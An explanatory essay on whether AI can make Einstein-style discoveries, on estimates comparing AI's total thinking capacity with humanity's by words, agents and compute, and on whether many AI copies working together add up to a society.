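Einstein had help with the mathematics, but general relativity was largely one person's achievement. A model that passed would therefore match the best person at one task, which is why Hassabis offers the test as one for AGI. To compare a model with all of humanity, the examiners would need everything that people found in the same period:

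coverage = findings of the period that the model also reaches / all findings of the period

If historians listed 200 major findings from 1911 to 1921 and the model reached 50, its coverage would be 25%. This measure favours people because, unlike on a list of open problems, they score 100% by definition. A model might miss most of the 200 but make other discoveries that nobody made until 1960, and a fair test would count those too.

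The test would also have to limit the number of guesses, because a model that proposed a million theories might include the right one by luck. Examiners can easily give too much away. If they ask a model trained only on text up to 1911 how gravity might be related to acceleration, they have already done some of Einstein's work, since choosing that question was part of the discovery.

Several groups have built such models in the past year. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"), relays a report in *Nature* on the results. An independent researcher trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. The researcher gave the model a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and the thought experiment about a lift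 that helped lead Einstein to general relativity.

The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it did not develop the thought. Mostly it imitated the language of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena. The attempt failed even though the researcher had provided one of Einstein's most important hints.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, Talkie, which they trained on texts from before 1931. They suggest asking such models to come up with later inventions, including the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, the abstract computer Alan Turing described in 1936 and the photocopying process Chester Carlson patented in 1942. The tests Levine and colleagues have published so far are simpler.

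In one of these, they gave Talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times* and measured how surprising each one was to the model, in bits per byte of text. The lower the probability a model assigns to the next piece of text, the more bits it takes to record it. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The rise may partly reflect how hard the future is to predict, but a description can also be surprising just because it contains a name or word that did not exist in 1930.

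In another test, researchers asked whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write computer programs in Python, a language that appeared 60 years later. The models solved some of the problems when given a few example programs and 100 attempts at each. The models had never read about a digital computer, so this is a small but real case of going beyond the knowledge in the training data, though with strong hints and many tries.

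Such models can still contain leaks, although Levine and colleagues describe them as leak-free "by construction". According to Zhang, the team found that its 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly. Archives give some documents the wrong date, and later text gets mixed in when libraries scan old books. A new edition of an 1890 novel, for example, may have an introduction from 1965.

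*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes training a model called TypewriterLM and trying to measure leaks of later text by asking it about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Without leaks, it should know the early events and fail on any after 1913. TypewriterLM and similar models generally respected their cutoffs, but the paper concludes that this test can't rule out leaks. Even a correct answer about an event before 1913 might come from a modern account of it. A single leaked page on curved space would also compromise Hassabis's test more than a thousand pages on the football results of 1950.

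Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 would be much easier, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that this doesn't work reliably, especially when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. A model that already knows the outcome may choose a productive approach without mentioning relativity.

Some researchers think the failures have a deeper cause than bad data. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws conclusions from given rules, induction finds a general rule in many examples, and abduction invents an explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy, a researcher at DeepMind, argues that Einstein had to jump from experience to new axioms, because he had too little data for induction and could not have deduced his starting assumptions, since everything else followed from them. Zahavy accepts that a language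 model might work out the consequences of those assumptions, but claims that its structure prevents it from making the jump.

An experiment that Zhang describes fits this view. In July 2026 the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned patterns in the orbits, but when the researchers looked for the law behind its predictions, they found a different incorrect law for each system.

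One model's failure to make that jump doesn't show that no language model can make it. Mullainathan himself considers an AI's May 2026 refutation of an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture a real conceptual advance. He thinks the AI introduced some small new abstractions, although it worked mainly by combining ideas from the literature. The later proofs, from October, are harder to reconcile with a strict limit on invention. But none of them required rejecting the accepted laws of physics, so Zahavy's narrower claim about new axioms remains open.

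The historical models are also too weak to settle the question. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of today's usable public text. GPT-3, from 2020, learned from a similar number of tokens and had 13 times as many parameters, and nobody expected it to discover a law of physics. If Machina Mirabilis fails to find relativity, the reason may be that no language model can make such discoveries, or only that small ones can't.

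Researchers can't easily remove this doubt, since the amount of text from before 1911 is limited. They could have a modern model generate extra training material, but that material might contain modern ideas. A later cutoff would help, because a model trained on everything up to 2012 could learn from far more text, and the examiners could ask it for the discoveries of the following decade. They would have to be very strict about dates, because many old web pages now contain recent material.

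If the cutoff were much later than that, the human baseline would include help from chatbots. To compare AI with the people of 2025, examiners would want to know what those people would have discovered next on their own. They can't learn this from the record of 2026, because it already includes the AI proofs.

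## Comparing the amount of thinking done by AI and by people

Altman's forecast that data centres could hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028 is about how much thinking AI can do, whereas proofs and exam scores show how well it can think. Testing the forecast requires a countable measure that applies to both people and machines. The obvious candidates are words, hours of work and computing operations. Depending on the measure, AI has already overtaken humanity or won't do so until the 2030s.

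### Words

In February 2024 Altman posted on X that OpenAI's models generated about 100 billion words a day and that all the people on Earth generated about 100 trillion. By his figures, people generated about a thousand times as many words as OpenAI's models. His figure for people is close to Educating Silicon's 115 trillion.

Two years later, Google seemed to have nearly closed the gap by itself. The company's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, reported that its models were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. The figure had been roughly 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. At three quarters of a word per token:

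3.2 × 10¹⁵ tokens × 0.75 ÷ 30 days = 8 × 10¹³ words a day

That is 80 trillion words, four fifths of Altman's figure for everyone on Earth. But Altman counted the words that models generate, while Pichai counted the tokens that models process, which very likely include all their input. A model that summarizes a 6,000-word contract in 100 words processes 6,100 words but generates only 100.

AI agents increase the difference because at each step an agent takes in the record of everything it has done so far. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, describes "extremely high prefix reuse" in this kind of work, meaning that the model has already processed most of the text it receives at each step. Pichai does not say whether Google counts that text again each time.

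Google has not published what share of its tokens is output. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that models read eight tokens for every one they write, which is reasonable for short questions and search summaries. For agents, it uses ratios of 25 to 1 and 128 to 1. It also cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all AI providers process a total of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 330 trillion words a day. The table applies each ratio to both totals.

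| Tokens read per token written | Google's output (trillion words a day) | All providers' output (trillion words a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 37 |
| 25 | 3 | 13 |
| 128 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

In spring 2026, AI systems processed about three times as many words as people said and wrote, but they probably wrote no more than a third as many as people did. The comparison of words processed is unfair to people because it leaves out what they hear and read. A lecturer who speaks 10,000 words to 200 students adds 10,000 to humanity's total, although the students together hear two million.

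Altman's forecast is about capacity, though, and data centres can produce more text than people currently request. Epoch AI estimated how much Nvidia's newest chips, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6, a large open Chinese model. They could have produced 20 billion output tokens a second if each request included 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if it included 128,000. That is between 32 trillion and 1,300 trillion words a day. With the shorter requests, the chips could have produced 11 times as many words as people say and write, so by this measure the 2028 forecast came true more than two years early.

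That result is hard to take seriously, because it compares everything a model thinks with only what people express. When a model works through a problem in intermediate steps, each step consists of tokens and adds to its total. When a person does so, nobody records a word. A common estimate of the speed of human thought is 380 words a minute, so 8.2 billion people who are awake for 16 hours think about 3,000 trillion words a day:

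380 × 60 × 16 × 8.2 × 10⁹ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵

By that standard, the chips of late 2025 could do the equivalent of 1% to 43% of human thought. Epoch AI expects their capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, which would bring it to between 0.4 and 17 times human thought by the end of 2028. The low estimates assume the long requests typical of agents, which do most of the difficult work.

### Workers

All these comparisons treat a model's word as worth the same as a person's. In October 2025 Epoch AI tried to find a better exchange rate, in order to estimate how many human-equivalents OpenAI could deploy with GPT-5. The method is a division:

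human-equivalents = tokens the company can produce in a day ÷ tokens a worker would need for a day's work

Epoch estimated the production figure in two ways. The first was based on the computing power OpenAI had available for inference, which was equal to about 480,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power. That was enough to produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on the roughly 4 billion ChatGPT messages that users sent and received each day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus an allowance for software that calls the model directly, these came to about 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion a day.

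The number of tokens per worker is much harder to estimate. At 380 words a minute, a person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to the work of 80 million people. But a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same job. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has timed people on software tasks and given the same tasks to models. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, so eight hours of work would take between 800,000 and 8 million tokens. At that rate, OpenAI's output would equal the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

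Epoch's overall median was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but about a five-hundredth of the world's workforce of roughly 3.6 billion.

The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, because using more tokens doesn't help with a task that a model always fails. Suppose a model can do 30% of the tasks in a typical office job. Seven million human-equivalents could then take over 30% of the work of about 23 million people, but could not fully replace any of them.

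A worldwide total also doesn't show how much seven million workers could do if they were concentrated in one field. Epoch put the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, so if OpenAI had been able to use its whole digital workforce for AI research, that workforce would have outnumbered those staff hundreds of times over. This comparison doesn't account for how well so many copies would work together.

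### Agents on the chips of 2027

A year later, Epoch counted agents instead of tokens. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) started from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Memory also limits how much text each chip can produce, because the chips have to read the model (about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6) and the stored data for each user's conversation every time they generate another token.

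Li and Bye used projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many Nvidia GB300 processors, or equivalents, it could supply. They then used test results to estimate how many agents those processors could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open models. In the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart puts the upper bound for cheap models at nearly 2 billion.

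These numbers fit Altman's date well, since companies need some months to install the chips they receive in late 2027. Extending them to the end of 2028 means adding one more year of growth. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The calculation below uses the slower rate for the low estimate and the faster one for the high estimates.

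An AI agent can run all 168 hours of the week. If the world's workers average 40 hours each, they work about 144 billion hours a week in total. All 8.2 billion people are awake for a total of about 920 billion hours a week.

| Agents at the end of 2028 | Number running at once | Compared with all working hours | Compared with all waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable models, low estimate | 86 million | 10% | 1.6% |
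| Most capable models, high estimate | 790 million | 92% | 14% |
| Cheap models, upper bound | 9 billion | 11 times | 1.7 times |

Waking hours are the better comparison for a claim about intellectual capacity, because a retired engineer or an unemployed graduate has that capacity whether or not anyone pays for it. By that measure, agents running the best models would fall well short of humanity in 2028, while agents running cheap models could surpass it.

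The table's figures depend on some generous assumptions, including that every chip runs agents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used only about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve users and the rest for research and training. If that split were typical of all AI chips, every figure would halve. Delays in building data centres would reduce the figures further.

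It also counts an agent's hour as equal to a person's. Epoch treats 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed that users will accept, which is about four times the speed of human thought. But agents also use a lot of tokens. At that speed, GPT-5 would have needed between 48 minutes and eight hours for the METR tasks that took people an hour, so its speed at best roughly makes up for the extra tokens. Newer models may need fewer tokens, and companies can pay for faster chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that a leading company at the end of 2027 will use 6% of its computing power to run a million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed. In hours of thought, that would equal 50 million people who never sleep, or 50 times the number of copies.

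### Computing power

The third approach ignores what the machines produce and compares the hardware with the brain. The usual source for the brain is a 2020 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* A brain has some 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. On average a signal passes through each one between once every ten seconds and once a second. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal:

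low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations a second

high end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations a second

He also looked at other evidence, such as the computing needed to do the retina's work, and judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match what a brain does, given the right software.

For the machines, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so it roughly equals one brain on Carlsmith's central estimate. The rest is arithmetic, and the resulting dates are a calculation and not a forecast by Carlsmith or Epoch:

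1. Humanity: 8.2 × 10⁹ brains × 10¹⁵ = 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations a second
2. AI chips: 2 × 10⁷ chips × 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10²² operations a second
3. Ratio: 8.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ 2 × 10²² = 410
4. Years to parity if the stock of chips triples each year, as it did in 2025: log 410 ÷ log 3 ≈ 5.5

Counting from the end of 2025, AI would match the amount of thinking done by people in the middle of 2031. The ends of Carlsmith's range put that date about four years earlier or later.

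| Operations a second per brain | Humanity's lead at the end of 2025 | Date of parity |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 4 times | Spring 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | 410 times | Mid-2031 |
| 10¹⁷ | 41,000 times | Second half of 2035 |

Three years of tripling would bring the stock to 540 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, the date in Altman's forecast. Divided among 8.2 billion people, that is about 7 × 10¹³ operations a second each. By this measure, the forecast comes true only if a brain needs no more than that, a figure within Carlsmith's range but well below his central estimate.

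The dates depend less on the details of the chip count than on the brain estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines its unit by 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs at about twice the speed assumed here. Using that speed would bring each date forward by about eight months, and at the low end of Carlsmith's range AI would have reached parity in summer 2026. But only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were probably running at the end of 2025, which would delay each date by two to six months. Chips also rarely reach their rated speed. For GPT-5, Epoch assumed that they ran at 5% to 30% of it during inference, and applying that here would delay parity by one to three years.

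Growth may also be slowing. The computing power of the chips that manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the whole stock grew at that rate, the central date would slip to mid-2032.

Tripling the production of AI computing power every year until 2031 would be extremely expensive. Epoch expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and reports that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, companies would have to multiply their spending by about 2.3 each year (3 ÷ 1.3). After five years they would be spending about $64 trillion a year, more than half of the world's current economic output. They would also need far more electricity. On the central estimate, parity means one H100 for every person on Earth. Each draws up to 700 watts, so at full power they would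 together need about 1.6 times as much electricity as the world now generates. Newer chips use less power per operation, but their efficiency would have to improve a lot. The 2031 date therefore probably requires AI to speed up economic growth first.

### Whether better software counts

Counting raw operations leaves out improvements in algorithms. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, humanity's 410-fold lead disappears in 2.6 years instead of 5.5, which puts parity in summer 2028. This matches Altman's forecast almost exactly.

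The match depends on the arbitrary assumption that one operation on an AI chip in 2025 was worth one operation in a brain, with all later gains in efficiency counted on top of that. Nobody knows the true ratio, and Epoch's estimate for OpenAI shows how wrong the assumed one could be. Epoch equated the hardware with 7 million workers, but the brain method gives only about 100,000 people for the same hardware, 70 times fewer.

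Much of the gap arises because a language model needs so few operations to produce text. At the speed of human thought, GPT-5 would use roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, which is 200 to 1,200 times fewer than Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. A brain also uses its operations to see, hear, keep the body upright and learn from what happens, all at the same time, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model is far more efficient. The brain method probably overstates people's contribution in a comparison of written work, but it may not if the comparison includes tasks such as looking after a toddler.

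### What "intellectual capacity" would have to mean

None of these counts measures quality. A thousand words of boilerplate count as much as a thousand words of a new proof. Human-equivalents include only tasks that a model can do, but an hour of routine work still counts the same as an hour of brilliant work. The chip count is the crudest, because many of the world's chips are used to recommend videos or select advertisements.

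Altman seems to have had quality in mind as well. In the same speech, according to Outlook Business, he said AI had gone from struggling with school mathematics to doing research-level mathematics. Including quality in the total requires a rule for adding up different kinds of thinking, and whether the forecast is true can depend on which rule is used.

Suppose that AI can do half of all mental work and none of the other half, and that data centres could do ten times as much of the first half as people do. If intellectual capacity means the total amount of work a group could do, and people's capacity is 1, then AI's is 10 × 0.5 = 5. Data centres would hold five sixths of the world's total, and Altman would be right. But if it means how much of humanity's thinking a group could take over, AI scores only a half and people score 1, so he would be wrong. The second measure seems closer to what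 most people would take the claim to mean, because a surplus of translation can't make up for a shortage of medical judgement. But it is very strict, because people already do all of humanity's thinking, so AI could never score higher than they do unless the measure also counted work that people can't do, such as proofs they have failed to find.

A forecaster who prefers to add everything up can calculate how good agents' work would have to be for data centres to hold more than half of the world's intellectual capacity. On the estimates for the most capable models, agents at the end of 2028 would work between 1.6% and 14% as many hours as people spend awake. An average agent-hour would then have to be worth more than about 7 average waking human hours on the highest estimate, or about 60 on the lowest. If the comparison is with people's paid working hours instead, the threshold is between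 about 1 and 10 hours.

Counting one agent-hour as seven of a person's waking hours is not absurd, given how much of the day people spend on things other than hard thinking. In mathematics the ratio may already be much higher, since OpenAI's model needed an average of about three hours of a subscriber's computing for each of its October results, on problems that mathematicians had left open. GPT-6 Astra failed to plan and run a small study to the standard of Epoch's staff, so for that kind of work an agent-hour may be worth nothing until someone has corrected the result.

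## Whether many copies of an AI add up to a society

An agent-hour can be worth seven hours of a person's waking time and still add nothing if another agent has just done the same work. Counts of human-equivalents leave out this duplication because they add agents together as if none of their work overlapped.

How much identical copies of an AI add to a group depends on what the group is doing. A jury pools its members' judgements, so identical copies add very little. A building crew divides up the work, so copies can add a lot if the job splits up well. They can also add a lot to a party of prospectors, who search in different places, if somebody can tell when one of them has found gold.

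### Pooling judgements

Pooling works because errors cancel out, as when a hundred people guess the length of a bridge. If they all relied on the same faulty map, their average would be as wrong as any single guess.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the cases in between, which *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives for language models that vote. Suppose N copies each make an estimate, and the variance of each copy's error (a measure of how widely it scatters) is v. Let r be the correlation between any two copies' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average then has N terms for the single copies and N(N − 1) terms for the pairs:

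variance of the average = [N × v + N(N − 1) × r × v] ÷ N² = v × [1 + (N − 1)r] ÷ N

With n independent copies, the variance would be v ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent copies that would do as well:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

As N grows, this number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Correlation of errors | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | A billion copies |
|---|---|---|---|
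| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | A billion |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The formula measures how steady the group's average is, which is not quite the same as how often the group is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a majority vote still converges on the truth if shared influences never push voters' chance of being right below 50%. Suppose a model gets one yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If a thousand copies vote, the majority will almost always get the first question right and the second wrong. Voting therefore makes a model more consistent, but it can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes.

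Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Questions with faulty official answers could explain some of this, because accurate models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. But the paper found a similar pattern when it compared models' ratings of job applicants' CVs with human ratings.

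*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. The panel was right 72% of the time, almost the same as its best member. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Cleverer ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap on any of the tests.

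Other groups of models also provided fewer independent judgments than they had members. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models from different companies predicted market movements, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that asking one model the same question ten times yields between one and two independent ratings.

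People's errors are correlated too. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters on the sentence test and two like it. By the formula, these figures imply correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, so any number of people would be worth at most 6 to 12 independent voters. The limit for models on the same tests is about 3, though the comparison favours people because a human majority defines the right answer. Still, if all eight billion people count as at most a dozen voters, humanity's advantage over a dozen people probably comes from something other than voting.

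Discussion can make the copies' answers even more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, let up to 30 copies of a small model read each other's answers and revise their own. On a hard multiple-choice test, the 30 final answers had about as much variety as 1.2 independent ones. On arithmetic problems, copies that reviewed only their own work had as much variety as about six independent answers, while discussion reduced this to 1.8. The copies corrected some mistakes during discussion, but they improved nearly as much when they saw answers to unrelated questions instead, so most of the benefit seems to have come from reconsidering their answers.

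### Searching in different directions

A search needs only one copy to succeed. If each copy has an independent chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of N copies solves it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1%, the chance that at least one of 300 copies solves it is 95%. But more copies won't help if the model can never solve the problem.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested how well teams of up to 30 copies of 13 small models use the correct answers their members find. On school mathematics, a single copy got 34% of the problems right, while at least one of 30 copies was right on 54%. Choosing the team's answer by vote barely improved on the single copy's score, because a vote picks the model's most common answer and discards a correct answer that only a few copies found. A checker that reliably identified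 correct answers would have raised the score to 54%.

The models also made rough numerical estimates, and the researchers averaged the copies' answers. About 87% of the squared error came from biases that all copies of a model shared. Averaging can remove only the other 13%, so it can reduce the typical error by at most about 7% (1 − √0.87). The measured reduction was about 6%. Averaging could not pick out the good estimates that some copies made. On 57% of the questions, at least one of 30 copies came within a factor of ten of the right answer, compared with 32% for a single copy.

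Copies are also less useful for a search if they all look in the same place. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Many answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The researchers also scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2. When the answers were to the same request, those from the same model averaged more than 0.8 for 79% of requests, and those from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

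These figures probably overstate the sameness. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to one question will naturally resemble each other more than answers to unrelated questions. They found no sign that the metaphors fall into just two clusters, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for the shared question, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. A fairer baseline is how much people's answers resemble each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that made this comparison on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

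### Dividing up the work

Members of a building crew can all think alike, but they need to coordinate, and that takes time. In a simple model of this loss, a team of N workers produces N^a times as much as one worker, with a below 1. If a is 0.7, doubling the team raises output by only 62%, and a million workers produce about as much as 16,000 would with no losses.

This penalty also applies to human groups. The Ringelmann effect in Bertalanič and Fortuna's title is named after Max Ringelmann, who found that each person contributed less as their group grew. Later researchers attributed this to poor coordination and slacking. If AI and people had the same exponent, the gap in their output would be proportionally smaller than the gap in their numbers. With a at 0.7, ten times as many agents as people would do only five times as much work, and a tenth as many would do a fifth as much.

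The best size for a team of agents can be small. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications each used fewer tokens as the team grew to about eight, then more as it grew further. Communication is a likely reason for the rise, because eight agents form 28 pairs and 80 form 3,160.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a broader controlled experiment with 260 combinations of model, task and team design. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with roughly the same total computing budget as the single agent. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In the second, a lead agent assigned tasks and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a lead agent with some direct discussion.

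| Task | Worst team, compared with one agent | Best team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line computer tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read company filings while another reads the news. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To build one type of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to make the wall, although only the third agent's work was necessary. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks.

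Kim, Gu and colleagues report that agents working separately amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about four-fold under a lead agent. Those figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they also limit what it implies for forecasts about data centres. The experiment tested whether splitting a fixed amount of computing among several agents improves results. A company with spare chips can add agents without taking computing away from the first one, so it may gain from adding them even where the teams in the experiment did worse than a single agent.

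### A very large proof

One team of agents has since completed a much larger task than any in these experiments. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and the agents translated a simplified version of his proof into Lean. The Lean version has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

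The agents wrote about six billion tokens. If a person's eight-hour day of thought amounts to 240,000 tokens, one person would need 25,000 working days, or about a century, to produce as much. In 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began leading a human effort to do the same job, which people expected to take years. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the agents' result, but a great deal about what formalisation, the translation of proofs into checkable code, can now do.

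Adding more agents was not enough to complete the project. In Anthropic's first attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab helped to build. The platform keeps a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs (DAPLab, 2026). An agent could choose an unproved statement from the tree and work on it without consulting anyone. It could also search for theorems that others had already proved. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, the people involved wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal, though they occasionally suggested what to do next.

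Without such a platform, mathematicians divided up the work of classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, but it took them decades. Scientific American puts the proof at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, spread over hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors.

The mathematicians who worked on the classification are hard to compare with the agents on speed, because the agents had a finished proof of Fermat's theorem to work from. The mathematicians had to find their proof and decide whose results to rely on. *Big mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, examines the role of trust and consensus in this collaboration, which spanned generations and countries. Lean did much of the work of deciding which results the agents could rely on. If a thousand copies make the same invalid step, Lean rejects it every time, so correlated errors waste effort but don't end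 up in the proof.

Lean can't check whether the statement of a theorem matches the original problem, so correlated errors could still matter there. Copies that check each other's statements may share a misunderstanding. For Fermat's theorem, Anthropic compared the final statement with one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. A new theorem may have no trusted statement available for comparison.

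The Fermat project is strong evidence that dozens of agents can divide up a huge job when they have a detailed plan and an automatic check on every piece, but few jobs in a hospital or a ministry have either.

### What copies can do that people can't

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. A developer can copy an AI system exactly, including its memory, and can pause a copy and restart it later. Copies can read each other's complete records. If they are similar enough, they can also share the changes learning makes to their internal numbers, so in principle every copy learns from what happens to one. By contrast, a surgeon who has done a thousand operations can pass on only a small part of that experience to a student.

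Copying also makes it quick to expand a workforce. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that improving computer chips at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but an organisation that already had an AI researcher could run about 20 times as many copies within hours if it took chips from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones.

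Large organisations of copies might need fewer layers of management. A chief executive can't talk to each of 100,000 employees, so information passes through several levels and loses detail at each one. An AI chief executive could, in principle, communicate with every worker directly. That would raise the exponent a, although the early attempts at Fermat's theorem show that fast communication doesn't guarantee good coordination.

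### Whether copies could become different enough

People differ because they have lived different lives. A nurse in Lagos and a fisherman in Norway have learned from different mistakes, see different things each day and want different things. They also have different incentives. A scientist, for example, may look hard for an error in a rival's paper because finding it would bring credit. But copies of one model start with the same training and usually the same goals. Genewein and colleagues point out that specialisation in today's AI teams is often superficial, because a developer gives the same general model different roles. They consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical models can gain from working together.

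Even superficial differences between agents can improve a team's performance. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) varied the agents' models, instructions and tools, and found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. In one test of school mathematics, eight agents scored 75% after a debate when they shared a persona and 86% when they had different ones. These were small models, which probably differ more in their weaknesses than the best models do.

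Combining models from different companies seems to add less variety than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.44 within the same company and 0.39 across companies. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixed teams made better numerical estimates than any of their members, but did not beat their best member on questions with a definite answer. Companies train their models on much the same public text with similar methods, so substantially different models would probably require different training data or a different way of learning.

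Access to different data is a more promising source of variety. If a developer placed a thousand copies in a thousand hospitals and let each one read only the local records, each would have some of the local knowledge that Hayek described, and their distributed knowledge would far exceed what any one copy knew. Errors that arose because a hospital had few patients of some kind would largely cancel out. But if the medical literature understated a drug's side effects, all thousand copies might start with the same bias, and they would correct it only if they gave enough weight to their hospitals' records.

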